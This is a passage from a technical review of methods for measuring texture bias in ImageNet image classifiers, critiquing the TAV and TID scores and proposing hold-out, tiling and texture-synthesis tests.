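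In the first two rows, *PT* and *PO* partly offset the error. Both are small when answers spread evenly, so the two-way split still gets the higher final score, though by much less than it should. The third row has the same *PT* and *PO* as the second, 0.50 each, but its remaining answers are scattered. The printed formula scores this pair about 15 times as high as the two-way split. With normalised entropies, its score is less than half that of the two-way split.

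Such values are realistic. ResNet-50's predictions for DTD's honeycombed photographs are the most concentrated in the table, yet their entropy is at least 1.13. The three listed classes contribute 0.51. The model assigned the other 17.1% of the photographs to classes that each received at most 2.7%, which adds at least 0.171 × ln(1/0.027) = 0.62. The other 46 textures also have entropies above 1.

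If a tester calculated TAV from these results with natural logarithms and no normalising, every texture would therefore have a negative entropy term. An object linked almost entirely to one texture would then get a negative score, while velvet, whose answers come from at least 19 textures, would get positive scores. This is the reverse of what the score is for. Base-2 logarithms would make the problem worse, since an even split between two options already has an entropy of 1 and scores zero.

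Hoak and colleagues don't give a base for the logarithm or mention dividing by the maximum. Their charts are labelled "Normalized TAV", but the paper doesn't define the term, and it could refer to rescaling the final scores. The rankings suggest that the scores avoid the problem. Feathered textures rank high with quill, goldfinch and macaw, so the classifier evidently assigns their images to several objects, and few other textures seem likely to produce "macaw". With natural logarithms, the printed formula would probably give the feathered and macaw pair a negative score.

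This is only indirect evidence. Before reusing TAV or comparing new scores with published ones, a tester should check the entropy function in the released code. Normalising also has the drawback of making the penalty mild, since a texture has to spread evenly over about 32 objects before its entropy term falls to one half.

### Eight models and a different set of textures

Hoak and colleagues calculated TAV from the 362,880-image version of PTD. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt, all trained on ImageNet. Each network has 56,000 scores, one for each pairing of the 56 textures with the 1,000 objects.

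Hoak and colleagues chart the strongest texture-object pairs for each network, naming 40 per chart. Eighteen pairs appear in all eight charts, including braided with knot, spiralled with coil, wavy with wig, waffled with waffle iron, knitted with cardigan, feathered with quill, and spiky with sea urchin. In *On Synthetic Texture Datasets*, Hoak and McDaniel ran TAV again on ResNet-50 and found the first three of these pairs among the strongest.

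The networks vary in size and design but were all trained on ImageNet, which is a likely source of these shared associations. The agreement could also partly reflect how Stable Diffusion draws the textures, since every network was given the same generated images. All eight networks are CNNs, so the results may not extend to vision transformers, although ConvNeXt borrows some of their design choices.

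For other textures, the associated object varies between networks or datasets. For each texture, the table compares ResNet-50's most common prediction on DTD with the highest-scoring object in the PTD charts.

| Texture | DTD, ResNet-50 | PTD, ResNet-50 | PTD, the other seven networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braided | knot | knot | knot in all seven |
| Striped | zebra | chime | chime in four; binder, radiator and web site in one each |
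| Polka-dotted | bib | strainer | strainer in five; bib and spotlight in one each |
| Marbled | velvet | eel | eel and paintbrush in two each; head cabbage, cowboy boot and carousel in one each |
| Cobwebbed | spider web | not in the chart | running shoe in three |
| Honeycombed | honeycomb | not in the chart | not in any chart |

Three of the four strongest texture-object associations in the DTD results for ResNet-50 are honeycombed with honeycomb, cobwebbed with spider web, and striped with zebra. None of these is among the pairs named for any network in the PTD results. The named pairs do include polka dots with bibs for ResNet-152, ConvNeXt and Inception-v3, but not for ResNet-50, where Hoak and McDaniel first described the link.

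Some of this may be because DTD can contain photographs of real webs and honeycombs, while Stable Diffusion may have drawn the patterns without the objects. If so, the high DTD shares came partly from recognizing objects. The change of measure could matter too, because TAV lowers the score of an object predicted for many textures, such as honeycomb in DTD. An error in the entropy terms could also remove strong pairs. Publishing the plain shares for PTD next to the TAV scores would help separate these explanations.

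Generated texture images may also contain objects. The strongest associations for freckled textures include sunscreen and mask in ResNet-50 and lipstick in ResNet-152. Stable Diffusion may well have generated images of freckled skin or whole faces, in which case PTD has the same flaw as DTD for this texture.

### Twenty-five thousand confident answers

Hoak and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 classified over 25,000 of the texture images with more than 96% confidence. They conclude that texture alone is enough for confident classification.

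The 25,000 images are about 7% of the 362,880. The network's confidence was lower for the other 93%, though often far above the 0.1% that an even spread over 1,000 classes would give. The result shows that some texture images produce very confident answers, but not that texture images usually do.

Some of the 25,000 may not be texture images. Hoak and McDaniel acknowledge that Stable Diffusion can produce objects when asked for textures. They later added a high-frequency filter to remove these objects, but the TAV scores came from an unfiltered version of PTD. If a prompt for a fluffy texture produced a picture of a teddy bear, a classifier that confidently answered "teddy" would be correctly identifying the object. Checking a few hundred of the most confident cases would show how common this is.

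### What an association can establish

If the images contain only texture, an association shows that a texture is sufficient to produce a particular label, though the label may be wrong and the network may have low confidence in it. The TAV calculation uses no photographs of objects, so it can't show what the network does with a photograph of a zebra or an apron, although Hoak and colleagues make the stronger claim that TAV measures a network's dependence on particular textures when it classifies objects.

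In the invented classifier from the beginning of the report, a knitted texture adds 3 points to "sweater", and polka dots add 1. Given either texture alone, the classifier answers "sweater" every time, so with natural logarithms both pairs have a TAV of 1 × 0.50 × 0.31 = 0.15. But when texture and shape conflict, the classifier always follows the knitted texture and never follows the dots.

TAV misses this because it counts only the top answer for each image. The classifier assigns "sweater" a probability of 87% for the knitted texture and 48% for the dots, but each image adds one to the count. Averaging the probabilities would preserve some of the difference, but it would still not show which textures the classifier needs in a photograph of a sweater.

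Even when a network does use a texture, this is not always a fault. Hoak and colleagues compare two of ResNet-50's strongest associations, waffled with waffle iron and paisley with apron. The grid pattern distinguishes a waffle from a pancake, so learning it may be justified, but paisley is not a defining feature of aprons.

To find out whether the network uses paisley to recognise aprons, a tester could digitally replace the pattern on paisley aprons with plain fabric and measure the change in accuracy. A large drop would show that the network relies on the pattern, provided that the same edit to other patterned garments reduced accuracy much less. The tester could also add paisley to plain towels and shirts. If the network then called them aprons, the association would be strong enough to override their shape.

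## Naming the texture in an ordinary photograph

Testing whether the textures that score highly in TAV also matter in ordinary photographs requires knowing which texture each photograph contains, but ImageNet has no texture labels. Hoak and colleagues therefore devised Texture Identification (TID), a rule that assigns any photograph one of PTD's 56 texture names. They hypothesize that if a network responds to a photograph much as it responds to striped images, the photograph contains stripes.

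### From an output to a texture name

Each texture has a row of 1,000 TAV scores, one per ImageNet class, which serves as a rough profile of how the network classifies images of that texture. TID takes the network's softmax probabilities for a photograph, compares them with every row, and picks the closest:

$$\text{TID}(x) = \arg\max_i \frac{p(x)\cdot TAV_i}{\lVert p(x)\rVert\,\lVert TAV_i\rVert}$$

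Here *p*(*x*) is the list of probabilities and *TAV<sub>i</sub>* is the row for texture *i*. The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no classes in common.

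Suppose there are only three textures and three classes, with the invented scores below. For a photograph of a window screen, the network assigns probabilities of 10% to zebra, 70% to window screen and 20% to velvet.

| Texture | Zebra | Window screen | Velvet | Similarity to the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Grid | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Stained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

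For grid, the products add up to 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.213. The two vectors have lengths 0.735 and 0.300, so their cosine similarity is 0.213 / (0.735 × 0.300) = 0.97, and TID labels the texture "grid".

Stained comes second despite its tiny scores because dividing a row by its length keeps only the proportions between its scores. The division also cancels the size of the texture's entropy term, which multiplies every score in the row equally, but not its sign. If the entropies are not normalised and the term is negative, it flips the sign of every score in the row, and the photographs that should fit the texture best come out as the worst fits.

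### Ten students and four options

Hoak and colleagues asked ten computer science graduate students to check TID's choices on photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 pictures kept out of training. Each photograph came with four texture words, one from TID and three picked at random. The students chose TID's word for 61% of the photographs, while guessing would have matched it for about 25%. If they recognised TID's texture in some photographs and guessed on the others, they recognised it in about 48%, and correct guesses on a quarter of the remaining 52% added the other 13 percentage points.

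Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". That is about half of what guessing would give, though the paper describes it as near chance.

The paper's main text reports 200 photographs per student, while the instructions in its appendix describe sets of 100, so each student may have completed two sets. The instructions also let students choose several words, and the paper doesn't explain how those answers were scored. If one matching word was enough to count as agreement, the chance level was higher than 25%.

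Some disagreements involved coiled snakes, which students called "swirly" and TID labeled "flecked". Hoak and colleagues suggest that the students responded to the snake's shape and TID to the pattern of its scales. But TID uses only the network's output probabilities. If its scores link snake classes to "flecked", it could apply that label to any photograph the network confidently classifies as a snake, even one too blurred to show scales.

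### Photographs with and without the usual texture

The team next ran TID on the whole validation set. They defined each class's dominant texture as the one TID identified most often, then compared accuracy on photographs with and without it. Across eight networks, accuracy was up to 66 percentage points higher with the dominant texture according to the paper's introduction, and up to 67 according to its results section.

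To compare confidence, Hoak and colleagues grouped the photographs by predicted class instead of true class. Networks were up to 40 points more confident when a photograph had the dominant texture of the class they predicted. The researchers conclude that accurate, confident classification requires the textures associated with the class.

They then applied TID to ImageNet-A, 7,500 photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues chose for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) because classifiers get them wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They deleted a photograph if a network classified any crop correctly or gave the true class more than 15% probability. They also kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, then selected clear, single-class pictures by hand. Of 81,413 downloaded dragonfly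 photographs, 8,925 remained after the first filter, 1,452 after the second and 80 after the manual selection. They estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

The ResNet-50 that Hoak and colleagues tested misclassified all of these photographs. In more than 90% of them, TID's texture differed from the dominant texture of the true class. In up to 60%, it matched the dominant texture of the predicted class but not that of the true class. The team concludes that texture bias causes these errors, and Hoak and McDaniel repeat the 90% figure to explain them.

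Even if TID's names are correct, these figures imply that at least 30% of the photographs match neither the true class nor the predicted class, since over 90% mismatch the true class and at most 60% match only the predicted class. The predicted class's usual texture can't have caused the network's error in the photographs that match neither.

### A window screen misread as a zebra

A larger problem is that TID names textures using the same outputs that determine whether the network is right. Suppose someone photographs the window screen again from an angle, and the network now gives 90% to zebra, 6% to window screen and 4% to velvet. The similarities become 1.00 for striped, 0.10 for grid and 0.07 for stained, so TID names the texture "striped". Since the dominant texture of window screens is grid, the photograph counts as having a mismatched texture, although it plainly shows a grid. The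 result would be the same whether glare, an odd angle or a zebra poster behind the screen caused the mistake.

If all the probability is on one class *k*, the similarity reduces to

$$\frac{TAV_{ik}}{\lVert TAV_i\rVert}$$

This expression depends only on the photograph's predicted class, so every photograph that the network confidently classifies as a zebra gets the same texture name. The main exception occurs when the predicted class has almost no score for any texture. Small probabilities for other classes can then decide the name.

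This makes a high mismatch rate on ImageNet-A likely even if texture plays no part in the errors. If the 1,000 classes were spread evenly over 56 textures, about 18 classes would share each texture. A wrong class picked at random would then share the true class's texture about 1.7% of the time (17 in 999), so about 98% of errors would count as mismatches. An uneven spread would lower that figure, but even with the classes split equally among only ten textures, it would still be about 90%.

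Networks often confuse related animals, which tend to have similar textures, so real errors are not random. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose ImageNet-A's classes so that confusing them would be a glaring error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. Hoak and colleagues remark on how few errors are between classes that share a texture, as two kinds of shark might. The choice of classes could explain much of that.

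The mismatch rate also leaves out one kind of texture error. If a network mistakes a window screen for a chainlink fence because both have a mesh, the photograph counts as a match when the two classes have the same dominant texture.

The accuracy gap has the same problem. A network could get 76% of photographs right, always put all its probability on one class, and make random errors. All the correct photographs would be assigned their class's dominant texture, as would 1.7% of the errors, or 0.4% of all photographs. Accuracy would then be 76 / 76.4, or 99.5%, among photographs assigned the dominant texture and zero among the rest. The gap would be over 99 points, although texture had no effect on the errors.

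Similarly, when the classifier is confident, a photograph tends to get the usual texture name for its predicted class, but other classes can influence the name when the output is spread among them. Some gap in confidence would therefore appear regardless of what the photographs showed.

These conclusions follow from the formulas, not a new experiment, and they hold fully only when outputs are concentrated. If ResNet-50's outputs were always concentrated, all photographs with the same predicted class would share one texture. Hoak and colleagues found an average of 2.53 textures per predicted class, including textures that appeared only once. So the predicted class greatly narrows down the texture but does not completely determine it.

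Another of their results fits this explanation. When photographs are grouped by true class, the average number of textures per class falls from 4.13 for ResNet-18 to 3.42 for ResNet-50 and 2.84 for ResNet-152. Hoak and colleagues suggest that larger networks may be less biased because they use fewer textures, or more biased because they depend on a few. But the average may fall simply because larger networks make fewer mistakes, so fewer photographs get the texture of a wrong class.

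The team used the network's outputs because a separate texture classifier would need training and could introduce its own biases, and because they were more interested in how the network interprets textures than in naming them as accurately as possible. TID suits that purpose because it finds the texture images that the network treats most like a given photograph. But to show that accuracy depends on a texture being present, the tester needs texture names that don't depend on the network's output.

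The human check only partly solves this. It shows that TID's names often fit what people see, but ResNet-50 classifies most validation photographs correctly. When ResNet-50 recognises a dog, TID can name the usual texture of dogs, and a student will probably agree that the dog is hairy. The names are most doubtful for misclassified photographs, and the paper doesn't report agreement for those separately. The students saw no photographs from ImageNet-A.

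Another finding is harder to attribute to circularity. The similarity between a photograph's output and its closest texture row was higher on average for ImageNet-A than for the validation set, which Hoak and colleagues take as a sign that ImageNet-A is more textured. More directly, the similarity shows that the network's wrong answers tend to be classes it also predicts for texture images, such as honeycomb. Misleading textures could cause this, but the network could also default to these classes whenever a picture is unclear.

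### Small objects and distracting backgrounds

Hendrycks and colleagues think networks find ImageNet-A difficult partly because they rely too heavily on colour and texture in some photographs, but also because they associate objects with common backgrounds, such as shovels with snow, and stretch concepts too far, such as by confusing tricycles with circles.

They also tested whether discouraging texture use would help. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, and training on images repainted in the style of artworks added only 0.13 percentage points. This training greatly raises shape bias, so it should have helped more if texture preference were the main cause of the errors. But it barely improves shape recognition, so texture could still be an important cause.

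Changing the framing has a much larger effect. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had volunteers draw a box around the object in each ImageNet-A photograph, then tested networks on the boxed part alone. Cropping removes most of the background but also enlarges the object, because the network resizes every picture to the same dimensions. The team therefore ran a second test that kept the object close to its original size.

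Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, instead enlarged each photograph and cropped to its centre, without using the object's position.

| Change, tested on ResNet-50 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on repainted images | 2.17% | 2.30% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Zooming in on the centre | 0.09% | 14.58% | Taesiri and colleagues |
| Cropping to the object, size roughly kept | 0.00% | 16.94% | Li and colleagues |
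| Cropping to the object, then enlarging it | 0.00% | 25.17% | Li and colleagues |

Removing the background therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain from cropping, and enlarging the object accounts for the rest. Part of the gain comes from how the photographs were selected. The filter kept only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, so almost any change can correct some answers, and just training a new copy of ResNet-50 raises accuracy to 2.17%. But selection can't explain most of the improvement, because EfficientNet-B7, which wasn't used in the filtering, also improved with cropping, from 38.09% to 49.29%.

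Taesiri and colleagues also counted a photograph as correct if ResNet-50 classified at least one of several crops correctly. With 36 crops the score was 55.68%, compared with 18% for their random baseline. This is an upper limit, because the team used the true labels both to select useful crops and to find the successful one. With 324 crops the score was 66.68%, but this is weak evidence about framing because random guessing would score higher. The team put the random baseline at 100% by multiplying the chance of one correct guess by the number of crops, though independent guesses among 200 classes would succeed at least once about 80% of the time.

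Small objects had also caused errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) attributed about 21% of a sample of GoogLeNet's errors, but none of the human errors, to small or thin objects.

Li and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions that contributed most to a network's prediction, on 100 ImageNet-A photographs. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, the highlighted region did not overlap the object. In one, the network predicted "stone wall" for a garter snake, and the highlighted region was the stone beside the snake.

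That example also shows that an effect of background can be an effect of texture, since stone has a texture and cropping to the snake removes it. Likewise, *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes a network that classified a jay pasted onto a beach as a sea lion. The network might have responded to the sand's texture, its colour or the scene as a whole. Zooming in also makes the object's own texture easier to see. The cropping experiments show that surroundings and size matter a great deal, but not how much of their effect comes from texture.

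*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) used software to sort the errors of 962 models by cause. On ImageNet-A, confusion between closely related classes explained up to 47% of errors on living things, and misleading associations explained at most 6.2% of errors on manufactured objects. Even for the best models, the software explained no more than about half of the errors. It had no category for texture, so the unexplained errors are not evidence for or against texture as a cause.

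### Names that do not depend on the answer

The most direct way to avoid the circularity is to have people name the textures without seeing the network's answer. They should label both correctly classified and misclassified photographs, and label the object and background separately. The tester can then recompute the dominant textures and the accuracy gap from those labels.

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) had annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical photographs of its class and mark which of 16 factors differed. The list separates texture, as in a sheared sheep, from pattern, as in stripes. Annotators marked a different texture on 878 photographs and a different pattern on 15,401.

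When texture was the main difference, the error rate of a vision transformer with 84% accuracy roughly doubled, from 16% to about 33%. That loss of about 17 points is much smaller than the gap of up to 66 or 67 points that TID produced. An unusual pattern was among the factors that reduced accuracy the least.

The two studies are not directly comparable. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compare unusual photographs with the average for all photographs, and they would class many of PTD's words, such as "polka-dotted", as describing pattern. In their study, only one person annotated each photograph, and a ResNet-50 selected the typical ones. Their results still suggest that an unusual texture makes errors more likely, though by less than TID's figures suggest.

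A separate texture classifier would be cheaper than human labels for a large collection. It should be trained on texture images alone, because a classifier that starts from an ImageNet network could repeat that network's mistakes. Using TID with a second ImageNet network has the same weakness, since other networks often misclassify the photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. A texture classifier can also have biases, as Hoak and colleagues warn, but these do less harm if they are unrelated to the object classifier's errors.

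A shuffled baseline would show how much of the published gaps comes from the method itself. The tester would give each object's column of 56 scores to another object at random, rerun TID, find the new dominant textures and repeat this many times. Each texture would keep a similar number of classes, but those classes would no longer have anything to do with it. If the shuffled scores also gave an accuracy gap of around 66 points, the real texture scores would contribute little to it. Shuffling the names of the texture rows would not be enough, because if "striped" and "hairy" swapped rows, the dominant textures would swap too and every gap would stay the same.

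To show that a texture caused an error, the tester has to edit the texture alone, as with the paisley aprons. Better names and a better baseline are not enough, because photographs with unusual textures may also have unusual poses or lighting. In the photograph of the garter snake, the tester could replace the stone with a smooth surface of the same average colour and brightness, then check whether the network still predicts "stone wall". The tester could also make edits of the same size that keep the stone texture, to check whether editing itself changes the prediction.

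Image generators can help make such edits. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a text-to-image model to add or remove one attribute at a time, including leaf and feather textures, and records how the classifier's score changes. A generator may also alter outlines or lighting, so the tester should compare the original and edited pictures and discard any edit that changed more than the texture.

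## Testing for textures that no collection contains

TAV and TID can find only textures in the collection. Hoak and colleagues acknowledge that a network may have learned textures whose structure no existing dataset contains, and that their method could miss them. A tester cannot count these textures by studying the collection, but can check how an analysis behaves when a texture is missing and can obtain unlabelled texture images.

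### What can be missing

Some textures have no common name. De Paolis and colleagues point out in their study of Gram matrices that DTD's categories reflect shared human judgements, not low-level image statistics. A pattern that people rarely need to describe may therefore have no category of its own. Toad skin and the top of a broccoli head are easy to recognise, but the nearest DTD label for both is probably "bumpy", which also covers jackfruit.

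Specialised images contain other textures. Şirin and colleagues studied classifiers for microscope images of tissue, where the arrangement of cells matters for diagnosis, and for satellite images, where some classes, such as herbaceous vegetation, are mostly texture. Specialists may have precise names for these patterns, but DTD's adjectives come from everyday English. DTD would therefore test a tissue classifier on images of things like lace and waffles instead of tissue.

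A collection can include two textures but not their combination. Each PTD prompt contains only one of 56 texture words, so the prompts cover none of the 1,540 possible pairs, such as striped knitting. If a network classifies striped knitting as "sock" but gives other answers for stripes and knitting alone, the scores for the separate textures won't show the link.

Finally, a network can be sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to people, and a list of texture words is unlikely to cover them. One of the tasks that Şirin and colleagues studied is telling real photographs from AI-generated ones, which depends on subtle, low-level differences between images of the same objects. Hoak and McDaniel also describe an attack that makes classifiers fail by overlaying artificial patterns on photographs, without access to the network's weights or training data.

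### Empty columns and weak rows

If a network classifies no image in the collection as "American alligator", it may recognise alligators without using texture, or the collection may lack the right kind of scales. TAV can't distinguish these cases, and it can't produce a score because *PO* becomes zero divided by zero.

Removing texture from photographs can help identify textures that a collection lacks. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing reduced accuracy unusually sharply for the American alligator class. If a class shows such a drop but no texture in the collection is strongly linked to it, the collection may well be missing a texture that the classifier uses to recognize that class.

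A weak result for a texture class is also ambiguous. In the DTD results that Hoak and McDaniel report, ResNet-50's most common prediction for smeared photographs is "mask", at 5.7%. The network may have learned nothing about smears, or "smeared" may cover several textures, such as wet paint, make-up and mud, each with a strong association that averaging hides.

ResNet-152's most common answer for the same texture is "paintbrush", at 5.0%, or about six of the 120 photographs. If only eight photographs showed wet paint and those six were among them, the share within that group would be 75%. A tester could have people sort the photographs into finer groups without seeing the network's answers, then recalculate the shares. Eight photographs would be too few to establish a link, and some might show an actual brush, but the result would help the tester decide which images to collect next.

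The bumpy row is nearly as weak, but its top classes have more in common. ResNet-50's top three are custard apple (7.3%), jackfruit (4.9%) and spaghetti squash (4.7%), all fruits. The smeared row's top three are mask, velvet and jellyfish, so the bumpy row looks more like a real response split among several classes.

### A hold-out test

TID can also mislabel a missing texture, because it always picks the closest texture it has. The tester can measure how often this happens by removing a known texture and treating it as unknown. The test below is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented.

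1. Choose a texture with a strong association, such as honeycombed, and set all its images aside.
2. Recalculate every TAV score from the remaining textures.
3. Run TID on the honeycombed images and record the names it gives them.
4. Check which textures now have the strongest links to the object "honeycomb".
5. Put the texture back and repeat the test with another one.

Suppose a network gives these answers for 100 images of each texture.

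| Texture | Honeycomb | Window screen | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Meshed | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Striped | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With each entropy divided by its maximum, the TAV for meshed textures and honeycomb is only 0.02, because most of the "honeycomb" answers come from honeycombed images. If the network puts all its probability on "honeycomb" for a picture, the picture's similarity is 0.09 to the meshed row and 1.00 to the honeycombed row, so TID correctly names the texture "honeycombed".

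Without the honeycombed images, every remaining "honeycomb" answer comes from a meshed image. The TAV for meshed textures and honeycomb rises to 0.15, and the picture's similarity to the meshed row rises to 0.55. TID now labels the picture "meshed", and the measured link between mesh and honeycomb is much stronger, although the network hasn't changed.

This is why the tester has to recalculate the scores. Deleting only the honeycombed row would leave the similarity at 0.09, which would make the gap look easy to detect. A texture that was never in the collection would not have affected the other scores.

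### Adding "none of these"

TID needs a way to report that no texture fits. Hoak and colleagues compared the highest similarity for ImageNet-A pictures with that for ordinary photographs. A tester could set a threshold for this number and return "none of these" for any picture below it.

To set the threshold, the tester needs images of known textures that were not used to calculate the scores. Suppose the results are as follows.

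| Threshold | Known textures wrongly called "none of these" | Held-out honeycombed images called "none of these" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% | 15% |
| 0.60 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 85% |

A threshold of 0.60 misses 40% of the honeycombed images, which still get a wrong name. When missing textures are rare, most flagged images can also be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 new images had a missing texture and behaved like the honeycombed ones, the threshold would flag 30 of them along with about 48 of the other 950. Fewer than four in ten flagged images would show a real gap, so someone would have to look through them.

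The choice of held-out texture affects the result. Removing "dotted" but keeping "polka-dotted" leaves almost no gap in the collection, so the tester should remove near-duplicates together. Honeycombed textures may also be easier to detect than most, because ResNet-50's response to them is so distinctive. Repeating the test with each texture held out in turn gives a fairer estimate, though textures that nobody has collected may still behave differently.

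A threshold on the output cannot detect a missing texture if the network produces the same output for a known one. For example, a network might confidently classify both hexagonal tiles and an unnamed coral pattern as "honeycomb". The threshold also works poorly on whole photographs. If a network recognises a teapot by its spout, its output may be unlike any texture's row, and TID would then report a missing texture when there is none. The test is therefore more reliable on images that contain only texture.

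### Cutting patches from a class's photographs

The network's training photographs are the most direct source of unlabelled textures. If a network trained on ImageNet learned to associate a pattern with alligators, that pattern probably appears in ImageNet's alligator photographs, whether or not it has a name.

The tester crops square patches from within the animal in the image, away from its outline, and keeps those that look the same throughout. Simple measurements can help sort the patches, such as how much average brightness varies between parts of a patch or how closely those parts match. Hoak and colleagues chose not to use such measurements because they quantify how textured an image is without identifying the texture. This limitation doesn't matter when the aim is only to find textured patches.

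The five-repetition rule that Lin and colleagues used would exclude most eyes and claws. It could also exclude broad patterns, so the tester should keep a separate set of patches that fail only this rule.

A patch of skin 56 pixels wide fills a 224-pixel picture when repeated in four rows of four. Enlarging the patch instead would make each of the animal's scales four times as wide, which might change the network's response. But the seams between repeated patches form a grid, which could lead the network to label the picture "window screen". Flipping alternate copies makes their edges meet but creates symmetrical figures that the animal's skin doesn't have.

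To check how much the tiling itself affects the result, the tester can also tile patches from other classes and blurred versions of the alligator patches. Suppose the network classifies 30% of the tiled alligator patches as "American alligator", compared with 4% of the patches from other reptiles and 1% of the blurred ones. The seams would then explain little of the response. The tester should repeat the test with patches from validation photographs, because the network may have memorised details of its training images.

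Even then, 30% would show only that something inside the patches is enough for the answer, which could be part of an eye or a row of teeth rather than a texture.

### Making new images with the same statistics

Texture synthesis can produce new images that share chosen statistics with a patch but arrange the details differently. If the network gives the same answer for the patch and for several of these images, the shared statistics are probably enough to produce that answer. If the answer changes, the network may have been using something that the new images lack, or reacting to flaws in them.

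Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, describe a grey texture with 710 numbers. Their method splits the image into four scales and four orientations using fixed filters, then measures four kinds of statistic:

- the distribution of brightness, including its range and skewness (17 numbers)
- how brightness at one position relates to brightness nearby, which captures repetition (125)
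- how strong filter responses occur together across positions, orientations and scales, which captures lines, edges and corners (472)
- how the responses line up between neighbouring scales, which helps distinguish lines from edges and captures shading (96)

Synthesis starts from random noise with the same average brightness and variance as the original. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the noise until its statistics match the original's, usually within about 50 rounds. Portilla and Simoncelli cannot guarantee that this works for every texture, but it worked for the hundreds they tried.

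They also removed each kind of statistic in turn and found textures that the method could no longer reproduce. Without the last kind of statistic, for example, copies looked flatter and lost detail in their shadows. They treat failures as stronger evidence than successes, because a copy that looks wrong shows that the statistics almost certainly leave something out, while a good copy shows only that the statistics suffice for that texture.

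Gatys and colleagues replaced these hand-picked statistics with the Gram matrices of a trained CNN. For layer *l*, let *N<sub>l</sub>* be the number of filters and *M<sub>l</sub>* the number of positions. If *G* is the original's Gram matrix and *Ĝ* is the new image's, the layer's error is

$$E_l = \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij}-\hat{G}^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

and the total loss adds up the layers, each with a weight *w<sub>l</sub>*:

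$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l w_l E_l$$

In the earlier example with two filters and four positions, moving the spots changed *G*<sub>12</sub> from 7 to 1. The matrix contains that entry twice, so the error is (36 + 36) / (4 × 4 × 16) = 0.28.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pass the original patch through the network and store its Gram matrices.
2. Fill a new image with random noise.
3. Pass the new image through the network and calculate the loss.
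4. Calculate how changing each pixel would affect the loss, then adjust the pixels to reduce it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops falling.

Starting from different noise gives a different copy, so one patch can produce hundreds of images. Using many copies removes the effect of one particular arrangement, but they all still represent one patch of one alligator, so the tester also needs patches from many animals.

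### GramStatTexNet

*GramStatTexNet* (DuTell, Yun and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It uses fixed filters like those of Portilla and Simoncelli, but matches the correlations between all pairs of filter outputs instead of a hand-picked selection. This gives 28,929 statistics for a colour image, compared with about 852,000 in the full version of Gatys and colleagues' method.

DuTell and colleagues compared several methods on DTD photographs. The table shows their average scores for 11 textures on DISTS, a similarity measure based on a trained network's features, where lower is better. The times come from a graphics card, except for the Portilla–Simoncelli method, which ran on a laptop.

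| Method | Statistics | Time per image | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portilla and Simoncelli, colour version | about 8,400 | 35 seconds | 0.36 |
| GramStatTexNet, more accurate version | 28,929 | 4.6 minutes | 0.29 |
| Gram matrices of random filters | 524,800 | 8.3 minutes | 0.25 |
| Gatys and colleagues | about 852,000 | 7 seconds | 0.21 |

DISTS may favour the method by Gatys and colleagues, because both use features from the same family of networks. On six other measures, GramStatTexNet scored better than that method in 32 to 46 of DTD's 47 categories. But most of those measures compare the two images position by position. Lin and colleagues consider one of them, SSIM, unsuitable for textures because a good copy can have its dots or scales in different places. DuTell and colleagues did not ask people to judge the copies, so the results don't settle which method is best.

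Some patterns are harder to copy than others. In the 11-texture test, GramStatTexNet scored 0.23 on a pleated texture but 0.40 on a chequered one and 0.45 on polka dots. If a network stops responding to copies of a very regular pattern, poor synthesis is a likely explanation.

GramStatTexNet has two advantages for testing classifiers. Its filters don't come from an object classifier, so the copies are less likely to preserve exactly what such classifiers use. Its statistics also belong to named families, which can help describe a texture that has no name. For example, crosshatched textures have strong fine-scale edges, and chequered textures have unusual brightness statistics, probably because most of their pixels are either dark or light.

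These descriptions do not isolate what the network uses. When DuTell and colleagues left out a family of 15,336 statistics, the copies hardly changed, because the other families contain much of the same information. No single family was enough to make a good copy. A tester could make copies with one family missing and check whether the classifier's predictions change, but unchanged predictions would not show that the family was irrelevant.

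If a patch is too small, its copy could keep an eye or a tooth intact. A colour patch 98 pixels wide has about as many pixel values as GramStatTexNet has statistics. In smaller patches, the statistics outnumber the pixel values, which may leave the copy little freedom to differ from the original. The tester can use larger patches or match fewer statistics. DuTell and colleagues got acceptable copies by matching only the 5,000 statistics that best distinguished textures, and in some cases by matching 1,000 chosen at random.

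### Exploring a learned texture space

Synthesizing a texture from a patch still requires someone to choose the patch. Lin and colleagues instead trained an image generator, StyleGAN3, on their texture pictures. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a texture, so each list is a point in a space of textures. Observers looked for training pictures that matched 50 generated textures and found matches for only eight, so the other 42 appeared to be new.

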